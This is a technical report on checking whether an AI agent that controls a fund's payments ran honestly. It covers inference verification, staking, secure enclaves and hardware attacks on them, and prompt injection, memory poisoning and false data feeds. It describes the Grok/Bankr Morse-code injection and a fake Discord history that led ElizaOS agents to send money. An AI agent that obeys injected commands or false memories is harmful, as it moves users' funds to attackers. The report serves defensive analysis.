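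A payment request may be only 50 tokens long, which is too short for such an average, but this matters less than it seems. If a cheaper model writes the same tokens as the advertised one would have, the fund makes the same payment. If the decisive token differs, δ at that position will be large unless the two options were nearly tied. A gate for single decisions should therefore use the largest δ in the answer as well as the average, though near-ties remain a weakness.

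A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. But it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write an answer by hand, run the right model over it, and report genuine internal values.

### Comparing hidden states

The protocol in *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness. Several of the researchers work for Gradient, a company that develops decentralised inference. The protocol splits a model's layers among groups of computers. In each group, one computer does the work and several others, chosen at random, recompute it. They compare hidden states, the values that one layer passes to the next.

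Checking takes less compute than generating because, as with an inference proof, one parallel pass covers the whole finished text. Wang and colleagues put the overhead at about 1% of inference, but in their own timings for a request with 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and one parallel check took 33, or 2.6% as long. The saving is probably smaller on a busy server that handles many requests at once. *DiFR* puts the throughput of this kind of parallel processing at three to five times that of generation.

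To allow for rounding, Wang and colleagues count how often two runs disagree about a number's exponent, which gives its order of magnitude. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, and the exponents differed in 30 of 1,024 sampled values. When the Nvidia machine ran a quantised version instead, they differed in 170. A limit of 5%, or 51 values, separates the two results, but the evidence comes from one model and one pair of machines.

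A paid checker may also be tempted to skip the work and report that everything is fine. To make this risky, the protocol requires each checker to post a Merkle root of his hidden states before he sees the provider's. The contract then picks random positions, and he must reveal his values there. If he invented his states and a fraction *a* of them is noticeably wrong, he passes *n* such checks with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which is about 1% for *a* = 20% and *n* = 20.

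Two gaps remain. The protocol compares the text with the model's own choice of token, but the formula for this check covers only the last token, so a provider might be able to invent the rest undetected. A randomly chosen group of checkers can also have a dishonest majority. If 40% of all checkers are dishonest, this happens in about 32% of groups of five. A provider can appeal to a larger group if such a group rejects its honest answer, but it has no reason to appeal if the group accepts a dishonest one. Any honest checker could still submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error, but Wang and colleagues themselves call such proofs impractical for large models.

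### How large the stake must be

Not every answer needs a full check if the penalty for a wrong one is high enough. Arbitrum Foundation describes a protocol based on this idea from Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run. The customer picks a random spot near the output and follows one path back through the layers, checking that each value follows from the ones that feed into it. This takes milliseconds, but a single path covers only a tiny part of the network. The check therefore offers only "a tunable detection probability", and the protocol also depends on the threat of a penalty to deter cheating.

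Let *p* be the probability that a check catches a false result, *g* what the cheat gains if nobody catches him, and *S* the stake he loses if somebody does. His expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*, or *S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Probability of being caught | Stake needed for a gain of $0.50 | For $8,000 | For $1,000,000 |
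|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $49.50 | $792,000 | $99,000,000 |
| 10% | $4.50 | $72,000 | $9,000,000 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $8,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | $0.01 | $81 | $10,101 |

Random checks work well against a provider that saves 50 cents by running a smaller model, but they are impractical against someone who can redirect the fund's money. At a 1% chance of being caught, deterring the theft of one 8,000 USDC payment would require a stake of 792,000 USDC, and the whole fund holds only a million.

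Yao and colleagues base the stake on the computing costs that someone saves by cheating. They also consider targeted manipulation, but count only the task fee as its reward and conclude that it isn't worth the effort. This may be right for someone who sells computation. But when an agent controls money, the reward is whatever money a false answer can move, so their calculation doesn't apply.

The formula also assumes that each stake backs one result at a time. Suppose a $50 stake backs 1,000 results at once, 1% of results are checked, and the provider gains 50 cents from cheating on each one. The provider will almost certainly lose the $50, but about 990 results will go unchecked, and it will keep the $495 gained from those.

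False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the test punishes honest providers as often as dishonest ones, honesty has no advantage, however large the stake. Slashing also doesn't necessarily compensate a cheated customer. In the scheme Yao and colleagues propose, the challenger and the committee receive shares of the lost deposit, but the customer doesn't.

### Why the payment has to wait

If the contract pays as soon as the answer arrives, a later challenge can punish the provider but can't bring back the 8,000 USDC. The contract should therefore hold the payment until the challenge window closes, so that a successful challenge stops it. The delay also leaves time to check this particular answer, so the chance of catching a false one can be far higher than 1%. If that chance is 99%, a stake of $81 is enough.

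The window has to be long enough for a challenger to fetch the data, run the model and get a transaction onto the ledger, even if the network is congested or somebody is trying to block the transaction. A dispute takes longer. With 30 rounds, two moves per round and an hour allowed for each move, it could last 60 hours. Suppliers can usually wait that long, but an agent that trades on current prices can't. The fund could let small payments through immediately and delay only the large ones. With a stake of $9,900 and a 1% checking rate, payments below $100 wouldn't be worth stealing.

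Delay protects the fund only if at least one honest challenger is watching. One is enough, however many others are dishonest, if the final check is reliable. Dishonest challengers can hold up genuine payments by starting disputes they expect to lose, so the protocol requires a deposit from challengers too.

The honest challenger needs money for this deposit and hardware comparable to the provider's. He also needs the weights, the seed and the complete prompt. If he can't download them, the contract has to treat the answer as false, as with the missing trace bundles in proof of thought. If the prompt contains confidential invoices, the fund won't want to publish it. It can show the prompt to a few chosen challengers, but then it depends on them alone to challenge false answers.

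A challenger also needs a reason to check. Suppose a check costs 10 cents and a successful challenge earns $1,000. Checking is profitable only if more than one answer in 10,000 is false. If providers are more honest than that, challengers lose money and stop checking, which makes cheating safe. Yao and colleagues address this with random audits, paid for by customers' fees. For large payments, the fund itself is the obvious challenger, since it could lose far more than a check costs.

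### Models that outsiders can't run

If a provider keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't re-run the model to dispute a result. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which the provider re-runs the model itself. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of its model. For each request, it also commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof after receiving the answers. The provider then recomputes the scores with the committed model and proves, without revealing the weights, how far the new scores are from the original ones.

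In the prototype, a secure enclave does this recomputation 400 to 900 times more slowly than normal inference. The slowdown is tolerable because audits are rare, and the extra work for ordinary requests reduced throughput by at most 1%.

Each audit detects little. For 8-bit quantisation, the detection rate per request was between 1.3% and 10.3%, depending on the model and the questions. It was at least 42% when the researchers swapped in a smaller model. Repetition makes up for the low rates. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit recognises 1% of those, each audit has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the auditor needs

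*N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

audits to catch the provider with 95% probability. Guo and colleagues estimate that an audit flags an honest answer less than once in 100,000 cases. This estimate comes from a fitted statistical model, since they tested only thousands of requests.

The argument holds only if a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. This is plausible for a company that wants to save on computing costs. But someone who falsifies only the answer that decides the fund's payment would pass the audit, because the auditor tests his own requests and not the fund's. The provider also has to cooperate by publishing commitments and answering audits.

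Without that cooperation, a customer can only study the returned text. *API-TAIL* tests how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the results for all their answers together. The test adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that still look unusual. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 US cents in total. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

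However, the test failed almost completely when answers from Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer, replaced some of those from the newer Qwen3.8-27B. With 10% of the answers replaced, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. With 25% replaced and 200 requests, it detected the substitution 7% of the time. The auditor also has to run the advertised model to score the answers, so the method works for open models that other companies serve but not for closed models.

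A customer can compare two collections of answers without access to the model's weights. One such test, MET, looks for statistical differences between the service's answers and answers known to come from the right model. In the experiments for *API-TAIL*, MET never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests, although those experiments used an adapted version of MET and come from the developers of a competing method. For a closed model, the reference answers have to come from the company that owns it, so a customer can compare a reseller with the official service but has no independent reference for the official service itself. The customer can compare its answers with those from last month, but a difference would show only that something has changed, which could be the model, its settings or the hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt.

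## Attestation by secure hardware

A provider that keeps its weights secret can run the model in a secure enclave, which requires neither a proof for every answer nor a challenge window. The processor shields the enclave from the rest of the computer and signs a statement, called an attestation, about the code it loaded there. According to Xia and colleagues, companies have adopted this approach more widely than proofs or challenges. Users must trust the processor's manufacturer and, as researchers demonstrated in 2025, anyone who can open the computer's case.

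### From the factory to the payment request

Intel sells two versions of the technology. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. On an Intel processor, the fund's agent would obtain the right to request payments in five steps:

1. Each processor has its own secret key, and Intel signs a certificate for the matching public key.
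2. When the agent's program starts, the processor hashes the code it loads into the enclave. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program creates a new key pair inside the enclave. A small Intel program on the same machine signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the new public key. It signs with an attestation key that the processor's own key certifies.
4. The fund's contract follows the signatures back to Intel's root key, checks that the processor's firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
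5. If everything matches, the contract stores the agent's public key. From then on, it accepts payment requests that carry a signature from this key.

Each key in the resulting chain signs the next item:

Intel's root key → processor's key → attestation key → agent's key → payment request

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the fourth step at 4 to 5 million gas, about as much as 200 ordinary transfers. The post is by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on enclaves. The contract performs this step only once per enclave. Alternatively, a service that the fund trusts could check the report off the ledger and post only the result, perhaps in ERC-8004's Validation Registry once that exists on live networks.

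The attestation report describes the program at the moment it started. If an attacker later takes over the program through a bug, the key inside the enclave keeps producing valid signatures. The contract should therefore let the key expire and require a new report.

### What the measurement has to cover

A measurement is useful only if the fund knows which program produces that hash. To find this out, the fund needs the source code and a build process that gives the same file every time. Without them, it can tell only that the same unknown program is still in use.

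The program also has to fix everything that decides how the agent behaves:

| Part of the agent | What the operator can do if the measurement doesn't fix it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Load a smaller model, or one with a backdoor |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Add an instruction to approve one supplier's invoices |
| Agent code | Discard the model's answer and sign a different request |
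| Tool connections | Connect the agent to a false supplier database |

Programs often load model weights after the processor has taken the measurement. The attestation can still cover the weights if the measured code contains their hash and refuses to load any others. If the code accepts any weights the operator supplies, the attestation is valid whichever ones it loads. The same hash check works for the system prompt and for the tools' addresses and certificates.

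As with inference proofs, the random seed has to come from someone other than the operator, who can otherwise restart even a fully measured enclave until it produces an answer they like.

Many agents use a commercial model whose weights their operator doesn't have. Only the agent code then runs in the enclave, and it sends each prompt to the model's provider over an encrypted connection. The attestation can show that this code sent this prompt to the provider's server and used the reply unchanged, so the operator can't replace the reply with his own. But the provider could have answered with any model, and the fund knows no more about which one it used than any other customer does. "Our agent runs in an enclave" can describe this arrangement or one in which the model runs in the enclave too, so a buyer should ask whether the weights are inside.

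Cloud companies add their own code beneath the customer's, and with Microsoft or Google the fund relies on code that it can't fully check. On Microsoft's Azure, according to the Ritual employee, the processor's initial measurement of a TDX machine covers a Microsoft program, which then keeps a separate record of the customer's software. Microsoft has published the program's source, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy matches it. Google signs the measurements of its start-up firmware but doesn't publish the source.

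### Speed, and what it cost in encryption

Early enclaves were too small for language models. SGX had about 90 MB of fast protected memory, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 GB even at one byte per parameter. Xia and colleagues cite work that divided up the computation of VGG-16, a much smaller image classifier, and cut the enclave's overhead from 26 times to 1.09 times.

Intel's current server processors can protect up to 1 TB of memory, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel weakened the encryption to reach that size. The same data at the same memory address now always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting anything. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they protected only 512 MB.

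Large models also need GPUs. Nvidia added this kind of protection, which it calls confidential computing, with its Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe it as extending the trusted area beyond the CPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark study of language models, reports a minimal performance penalty inside the GPU. Other researchers assume a 15–20% slowdown, based on Nvidia's material. Even 20% is negligible compared with the overhead of an inference proof.

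The GPU is another component that outsiders can't easily inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study by IBM researchers and others, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary and highly complex. The researchers found that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU but not the data that organises the message queue.

### Three attacks with cheap equipment

A processor stores most of its data in separate memory modules, so it has to encrypt that data. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a memory module and the circuit board. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham and Durham, and the university puts the cost of the device at under 50 euros. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, the second with a colleague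 from a private company.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Products attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's attestation indirectly |
| Main effect | Theft of attestation keys | Reading and changing protected memory | Theft of attestation keys (Intel) and of a program's signing keys (AMD) |

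All three require physical access to the machine. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attackers don't need a laboratory. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

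Researchers extracted the processor's own key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status, "UpToDate". With that key, they could sign reports for programs running outside any enclave, on any computer. They also passed the GPU check by presenting a different computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, while a language-model application ran unprotected.

Smart contracts can't detect such a forgery. The Ritual employee describes a test in which the researchers filled a forged TDX report with meaningless measurements. The report passed the on-ledger check of Automata, whose verification contracts many projects use. The contract correctly found the signatures valid. A list of approved measurements would have caught this, but the researchers could just as easily have copied approved measurements into the report.

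Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD likewise considers such attacks out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations.

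*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the chip's attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it could forge reports showing fully updated firmware. This makes the firmware check in the fourth step worthless for that chip.

### When the suspect owns the machine

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider won't get physical access to the memory modules. The customer trusts Google to protect the building and uses the enclave mainly against intruders and curious staff.

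In an open network, the enclave is supposed to restrain the node operator, who may keep the machine at home. The operator has physical access to the machine, controls its kernel and can take as much time as they want. One stolen payment of 8,000 USDC would cover $1,000 of equipment eight times over.

An attacker can also use one stolen key to register a hundred nonexistent enclaves, each with a valid report, and outvote the honest ones. Intel can revoke a processor's key, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and the stolen key in the TEE.fail tests came from a machine that still looked trustworthy.

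WireTap recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary participants as trusted nodes. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. A main reason these networks had used enclaves was to let strangers join.

A less drastic remedy is to add evidence of the machine's location. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a hosting company's signed statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it weren't available when the Ritual employee wrote. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to check which company has the hardware, but contracts couldn't read its results. The project plans to use a cryptographic method from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on how to show that a protected virtual machine runs in a data centre.

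Amazon's Nitro is simpler. It doesn't encrypt memory, and Amazon signs the attestation, so a valid signature also shows that the program ran on Amazon's infrastructure. A contract can check the signature directly, though this takes about 63 million gas. This is probably enough for a fund willing to trust Amazon. But the fund is then trusting a large company instead of an unknown operator, and a network built this way isn't very decentralised.

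### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, accept that enclaves can fail and use attestation only for a provisional answer. The researchers work for DGrid AI, and their protocol has three phases:

1. The user encrypts the prompt for the enclave. The enclave runs the model, and the hardware signs hashes of the prompt and the response. After about half a second, the user has an attested answer.
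2. The contract selects some answers at random, and the provider has to supply a zero-knowledge proof for each of them. The suggested rate is 1%.
3. Until a challenge window closes, anyone can re-run the model and dispute the answer through bisection.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can get a false answer through the first phase, but the answer must still survive the other two. It becomes final only if the enclave is broken and no challenge succeeds, so the combination protects better than either method alone. That added protection comes only when the challenge window closes, typically after seven days according to Chan and colleagues, so a contract that pays after half a second relies on the hardware alone.

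The claimed average delay of 0.8 seconds doesn't fit the rest of the paper. If *T* is the time for one proof, their formula for a 1% checking rate gives

average delay = 0.5 + 0.01 × *T* seconds.

The average would be 0.8 seconds only if a proof took 30 seconds. The paper puts proofs for a model with 7 billion parameters at more than 1,200 seconds, which would make the average at least 12.5 seconds. With the 92.5 seconds that Solberg reports for Sable, the average would be about 1.4 seconds. All the paper's results come from simulations, including the 15–20% slowdown for the hardware.

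The claimed cost of 7 cents per query has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that checking a proof on the ledger costs $45, so checking 1% of answers adds 45 cents per query, for a total of 52 cents. Their algorithm reduces this cost by making one random decision per batch and checking only one answer from a chosen batch. But with 100 answers in a batch, each answer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked, while their deterrence argument assumes 1 in 100.

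Two gaps in the design matter more than the arithmetic. First, challengers need the prompt, but the user encrypted it for the enclave and the provider doesn't publish it. The protocol relies on an honest challenger, who must therefore be the user or someone the user shows the prompt to. Second, the signed data contain no hash of the weights. The measurement identifies the program, but the program loads the weights later, so the measurement rules out a smaller model only if the program also checks the weights. Chan and colleagues say the measurement makes substituting a smaller model impossible, but the protocol doesn't specify such a check.

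For a $1,000 trade, they suggest raising the checking rate to 100%. By that standard, the fund's 8,000 USDC payment would always need a zero-knowledge proof, and the enclave would provide only a fast preliminary answer.

### Whom the fund has to trust

Xia and colleagues count the trusted parties for each method: none for a zero-knowledge proof, one honest challenger for optimistic verification and one manufacturer for an enclave. The enclave count is too low for an agent on someone else's server. The fund has to trust the processor maker, the GPU maker, the firmware developers and anyone with physical access to the server, and a failure by any of them can undermine the attestation.

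| | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running with challenges | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust beyond the ledger | Cryptography and its implementation | One honest challenger with the weights, prompt and seed | Manufacturers, firmware, physical custodian |
| Works with secret weights | Yes | No, unless the provider takes part | Yes |
| Delay before payment | About a minute and a half with Sable | The challenge window | Little more than the model's own running time |
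| Repair after a flaw | New software | New software | New software for some flaws, new chips for others |

Failures of attestation can also be harder to detect afterwards. If challengers miss a false answer, anyone who obtains the data can still show later that it was wrong. But a report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, so the fund may never learn that it relied on a forgery.

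Governments are also a threat, because they can order companies to cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

A fund can reduce its dependence on any one machine by using several. Suppose three operators each run the agent in an enclave, the contract pays only if all three request the same payment, and each enclave has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are is

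0.05³ = 0.0125%.

The chance that at least one is compromised, and leaks the confidential invoices, is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Adding enclaves thus protects the money better but makes the secrets less secure. Both figures hold only if the enclaves fail independently, but a flaw like the one in EPYC Milan can affect every chip of that type. The fund should therefore choose enclaves with different chip manufacturers as well as different operators.

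## Manipulated inputs to a correctly run agent

Suppose an approved supplier delivers goods worth 800 USDC, and a dishonest employee there changes the invoice to 8,000. The fund's agent reads the altered invoice and asks to pay 8,000 USDC. An inference proof correctly shows that *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*), because the altered invoice is the *x* that the model received. Anyone who re-runs the model gets the same answer, an enclave would sign it, and the log matches its hash on the ledger. The amount is below the limit and the supplier is approved, so every check passes and the fund overpays by 7,200 USDC.

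Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write everything an agent takes into account as

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*),

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is data from outside, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *h* is the stored history. An attacker can change one of these parts and leave the model, its weights and its code alone.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Example |
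|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the agent reads | The invoice contains a command to skip the comparison with the order |
| Memory manipulation | The agent's stored history | A false note claims that the fund no longer compares this supplier's invoices with orders |
| False data | A fact or number from outside | The invoice gives a wrong amount, or a feed reports a wrong exchange rate |

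### Commands hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it is given to process as one sequence of text. Markers label the parts, but the model is only trained to treat them differently, and no mechanism enforces the distinction.

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares obvious hijacks with small changes to the user's own task. In one banking task, the hijack tells the agent to change the user's password. The subtler attacks tell it to schedule the payment the user wanted, but a day late or for 51 instead of 50. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts worked on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

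| Model | Obvious hijack | Harmful change to the task | Incorrect change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 5.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 | 5.2 | 21.5 |

The late payment counts as an incorrect change and the inflated one as a harmful change, so the column with the most alarming results isn't the best match for an inflated invoice. The researchers also used different success checks for hijacks and for changes to the task, and they ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off. Despite these limitations, a model that refuses to change a password may well accept a wrong date.

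Other tests found very different attack success rates. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested commands hidden in industrial documents, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. The rate for procurement documents was 62.8%, rising to 74% when the attack was meant to falsify the content.

Attackers can also keep trying. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who sent 200 invoices would have a

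1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios. The participants also saw more of the agent's conversation than most attackers would. But a successful attack usually had to stay hidden in the agent's final answer too, so a person who read only that answer would have noticed nothing.

The fund can reduce the risk by giving the agent less discretion. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases when the user fully specified the task, and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action open. "Pay this invoice if it matches the order" is therefore a safer instruction than "deal with today's post".

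### The Grok and Bankr losses

Bankr is a trading service that carries out orders written in plain language. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and posted the result in a reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, the bot transferred 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

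The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but hadn't carried the block over to the latest version of its agent. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had come back.

Proofs of inference wouldn't have prevented the loss. Grok decoded the message correctly, Bankr's bot interpreted the order correctly, and nobody stole a private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the failure to the system around the model, which gave the model's output too much authority.

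On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 more wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes the founder of a blockchain security firm, who suspected another prompt injection through Grok, but one victim believed the attacker had obtained the private keys. The article gives no confirmed cause, so this loss is weaker evidence of input manipulation than the first.

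### False entries in the agent's memory

Patlan and colleagues studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. Separate plugins hold the private keys and the model never sees them, but the model decides when a plugin acts.

The researchers first replied to an agent's post on X with a request for 0.001 ETH, Ethereum's currency. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then on Ethereum itself. They stopped this attack by labelling outside text as untrusted data and warning the model about it.

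The label didn't stop an attack through the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept conversations with all users on all platforms in one database. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message that imitated an earlier conversation and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent retrieved the false history and sent test money to the attacker's wallet.

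The CrAIBench benchmark measures the effect with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. It places the same core text either in a tool's output or in the agent's memory. On trading tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 obeyed 3 of 390 commands in tool outputs (0.8%) and acted on 288 of 390 false memories (74%). An instruction to ask for confirmation before each transaction reduced the rate for false memories to 36%. It also made some agents much worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 11 of 78 ordinary trading tasks with the instruction, compared with 68 without it.

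Memory attacks weren't always so much stronger. On the same trading tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 acted on 75% of the commands in tool outputs and 79% of the false memories. On basic blockchain tasks, commands in tool outputs succeeded more often than false memories, at 90% against 78%. The benchmark also presents memories alongside the user's request, where instructions normally appear, which may explain part of the gap for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

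Training a model on examples of memory attacks helped more than warnings. It cut the attacks' success rate against a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 85.1% to 1.7%, although this test covered only single-step tasks.

A memory attack works only if the agent stores a false entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps, using documents to plant the false memories. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that targeted an agent's actions. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. Across all three steps, the highest success rate for attacks on agent actions was 66%.

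An agent may retrieve a false memory entry without acting on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several models with several memory systems. With the Letta memory system, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the false entry every time but did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with Letta, retrieved it in 72% of cases but did what the attacker wanted in 46%. *MemPoison* (2026) found that false entries from tools and other agents did more damage than those from users.

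Storing a hash of the agent's memory on a ledger would reveal any direct edit to the database. It wouldn't help in the Discord attack, because the agent stored the false entry itself and the hash would cover it like any other. The fund's agent should instead record who supplied each entry and ignore entries from outsiders when it prepares a payment.

### Wrong numbers from a data feed

A data feed, or oracle, can mislead an agent without containing a hidden command. Suppose a supplier bills a fund 5,000 euros when one euro is worth 1.10 USDC, so the fund owes 5,500 USDC. If the exchange-rate feed reports 1.60, the agent multiplies correctly but asks to pay 8,000 USDC, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands does not catch the error.

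An attacker can also spread the falsehood over many sources. Patlan and colleagues describe, but didn't test, an attack on agents that trade on social media sentiment. The attacker creates many fake accounts that praise a token, waits for the agent to buy it at an inflated price, and then sells.

Taking the median of several independent feeds can limit the error. Suppose three honest feeds report 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11, and two dishonest ones report 1.60. The mean is 1.30, but the median is 1.11, so the fund would pay 5,550 USDC, only 50 too many. As with ratings, an attacker must control a majority, here three of the five feeds, to push the median outside the range of the honest reports.

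If each of the five feeds has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least three are wrong about 0.12% of the time. If all five copy the same exchange, the risk is still 5%, so the fund needs to know where each feed gets its numbers.

A single invoice has no competing data feeds to check it against, but the fund has its own order and delivery note for the same purchase. Both would show goods worth 800 USDC, so comparing the invoice with them would have caught the altered amount, unless the same person could also change those records.

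### Proving which server sent the data

A supplier could sign its invoices with a private key. The signature would expose any change made after signing, but if the dishonest employee alters the amount before the invoice is signed, the false invoice will still have a valid signature.

Most websites don't sign the data they send. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, doesn't sign it either, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, and adding signatures would require websites to upgrade. Both ends of a TLS connection share the same secret keys, so an agent's operator could write a false page and encrypt it as if the server had sent it. A saved copy of the connection therefore doesn't prove to the fund what the server sent.

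Protocols known as zkTLS solve this problem without any change to the website. *TrustedARI* (2026) distinguishes a notary mode from a proxy mode. With a notary, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The agent and the notary open the connection to the supplier's website together. Each holds only a share of the secret keys, so the agent can't forge the server's messages alone.
2. The agent requests the invoice and commits to the encrypted reply before it learns the notary's share.
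3. The notary signs a statement about this session.
4. The agent reveals the amount to the fund, or proves something about it in zero knowledge, and keeps the rest of the page private.

In proxy mode, the agent's traffic passes through an intermediary that sees the encrypted messages, and the agent then proves what they contain. A secure enclave can also fetch the page and sign the result. Companies often call this enclave method zkTLS too, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes that name as a misnomer because the method involves no zero-knowledge proof.

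All these methods depend on the intermediary. Grigor and colleagues assume that the notary follows the protocol and keeps its signing key secret. An operator who controls the notary can invent the whole conversation. A dishonest proxy could also vouch for messages the real server never sent. Using a public notary service or splitting the notary role among several organisations reduces this risk. Grigor and colleagues argue that a notary requires less trust than secure hardware. This is plausible if the fund chooses the notary, but not if the operator does.

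*πCreds* (2026) defines an oracle by its guarantees of provenance (where the data came from) and integrity (nobody changed them on the way). Neither guarantees that the data are true. If the altered invoice is on the supplier's website, a zkTLS proof correctly shows that the supplier's server sent a bill for 8,000 USDC. On a site like X, the proof identifies the company that runs the server, but a stranger may have written the text.

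An operator could also fetch an exchange rate every minute and submit only the one that suits him, with a valid proof. The fund's rules should therefore fix the source and the time in advance.

### Keeping commands apart from data

Filters are meant to remove hidden commands before the model reads them. In the *AutoDojo* tests on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from below 10% to zero. But the agent then completed only 54.4% of its ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%, and attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Developers can also train a model to resist prompt injection, but Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, still made the incorrect changes in 21.5% of cases in the tests by Gong and colleagues.

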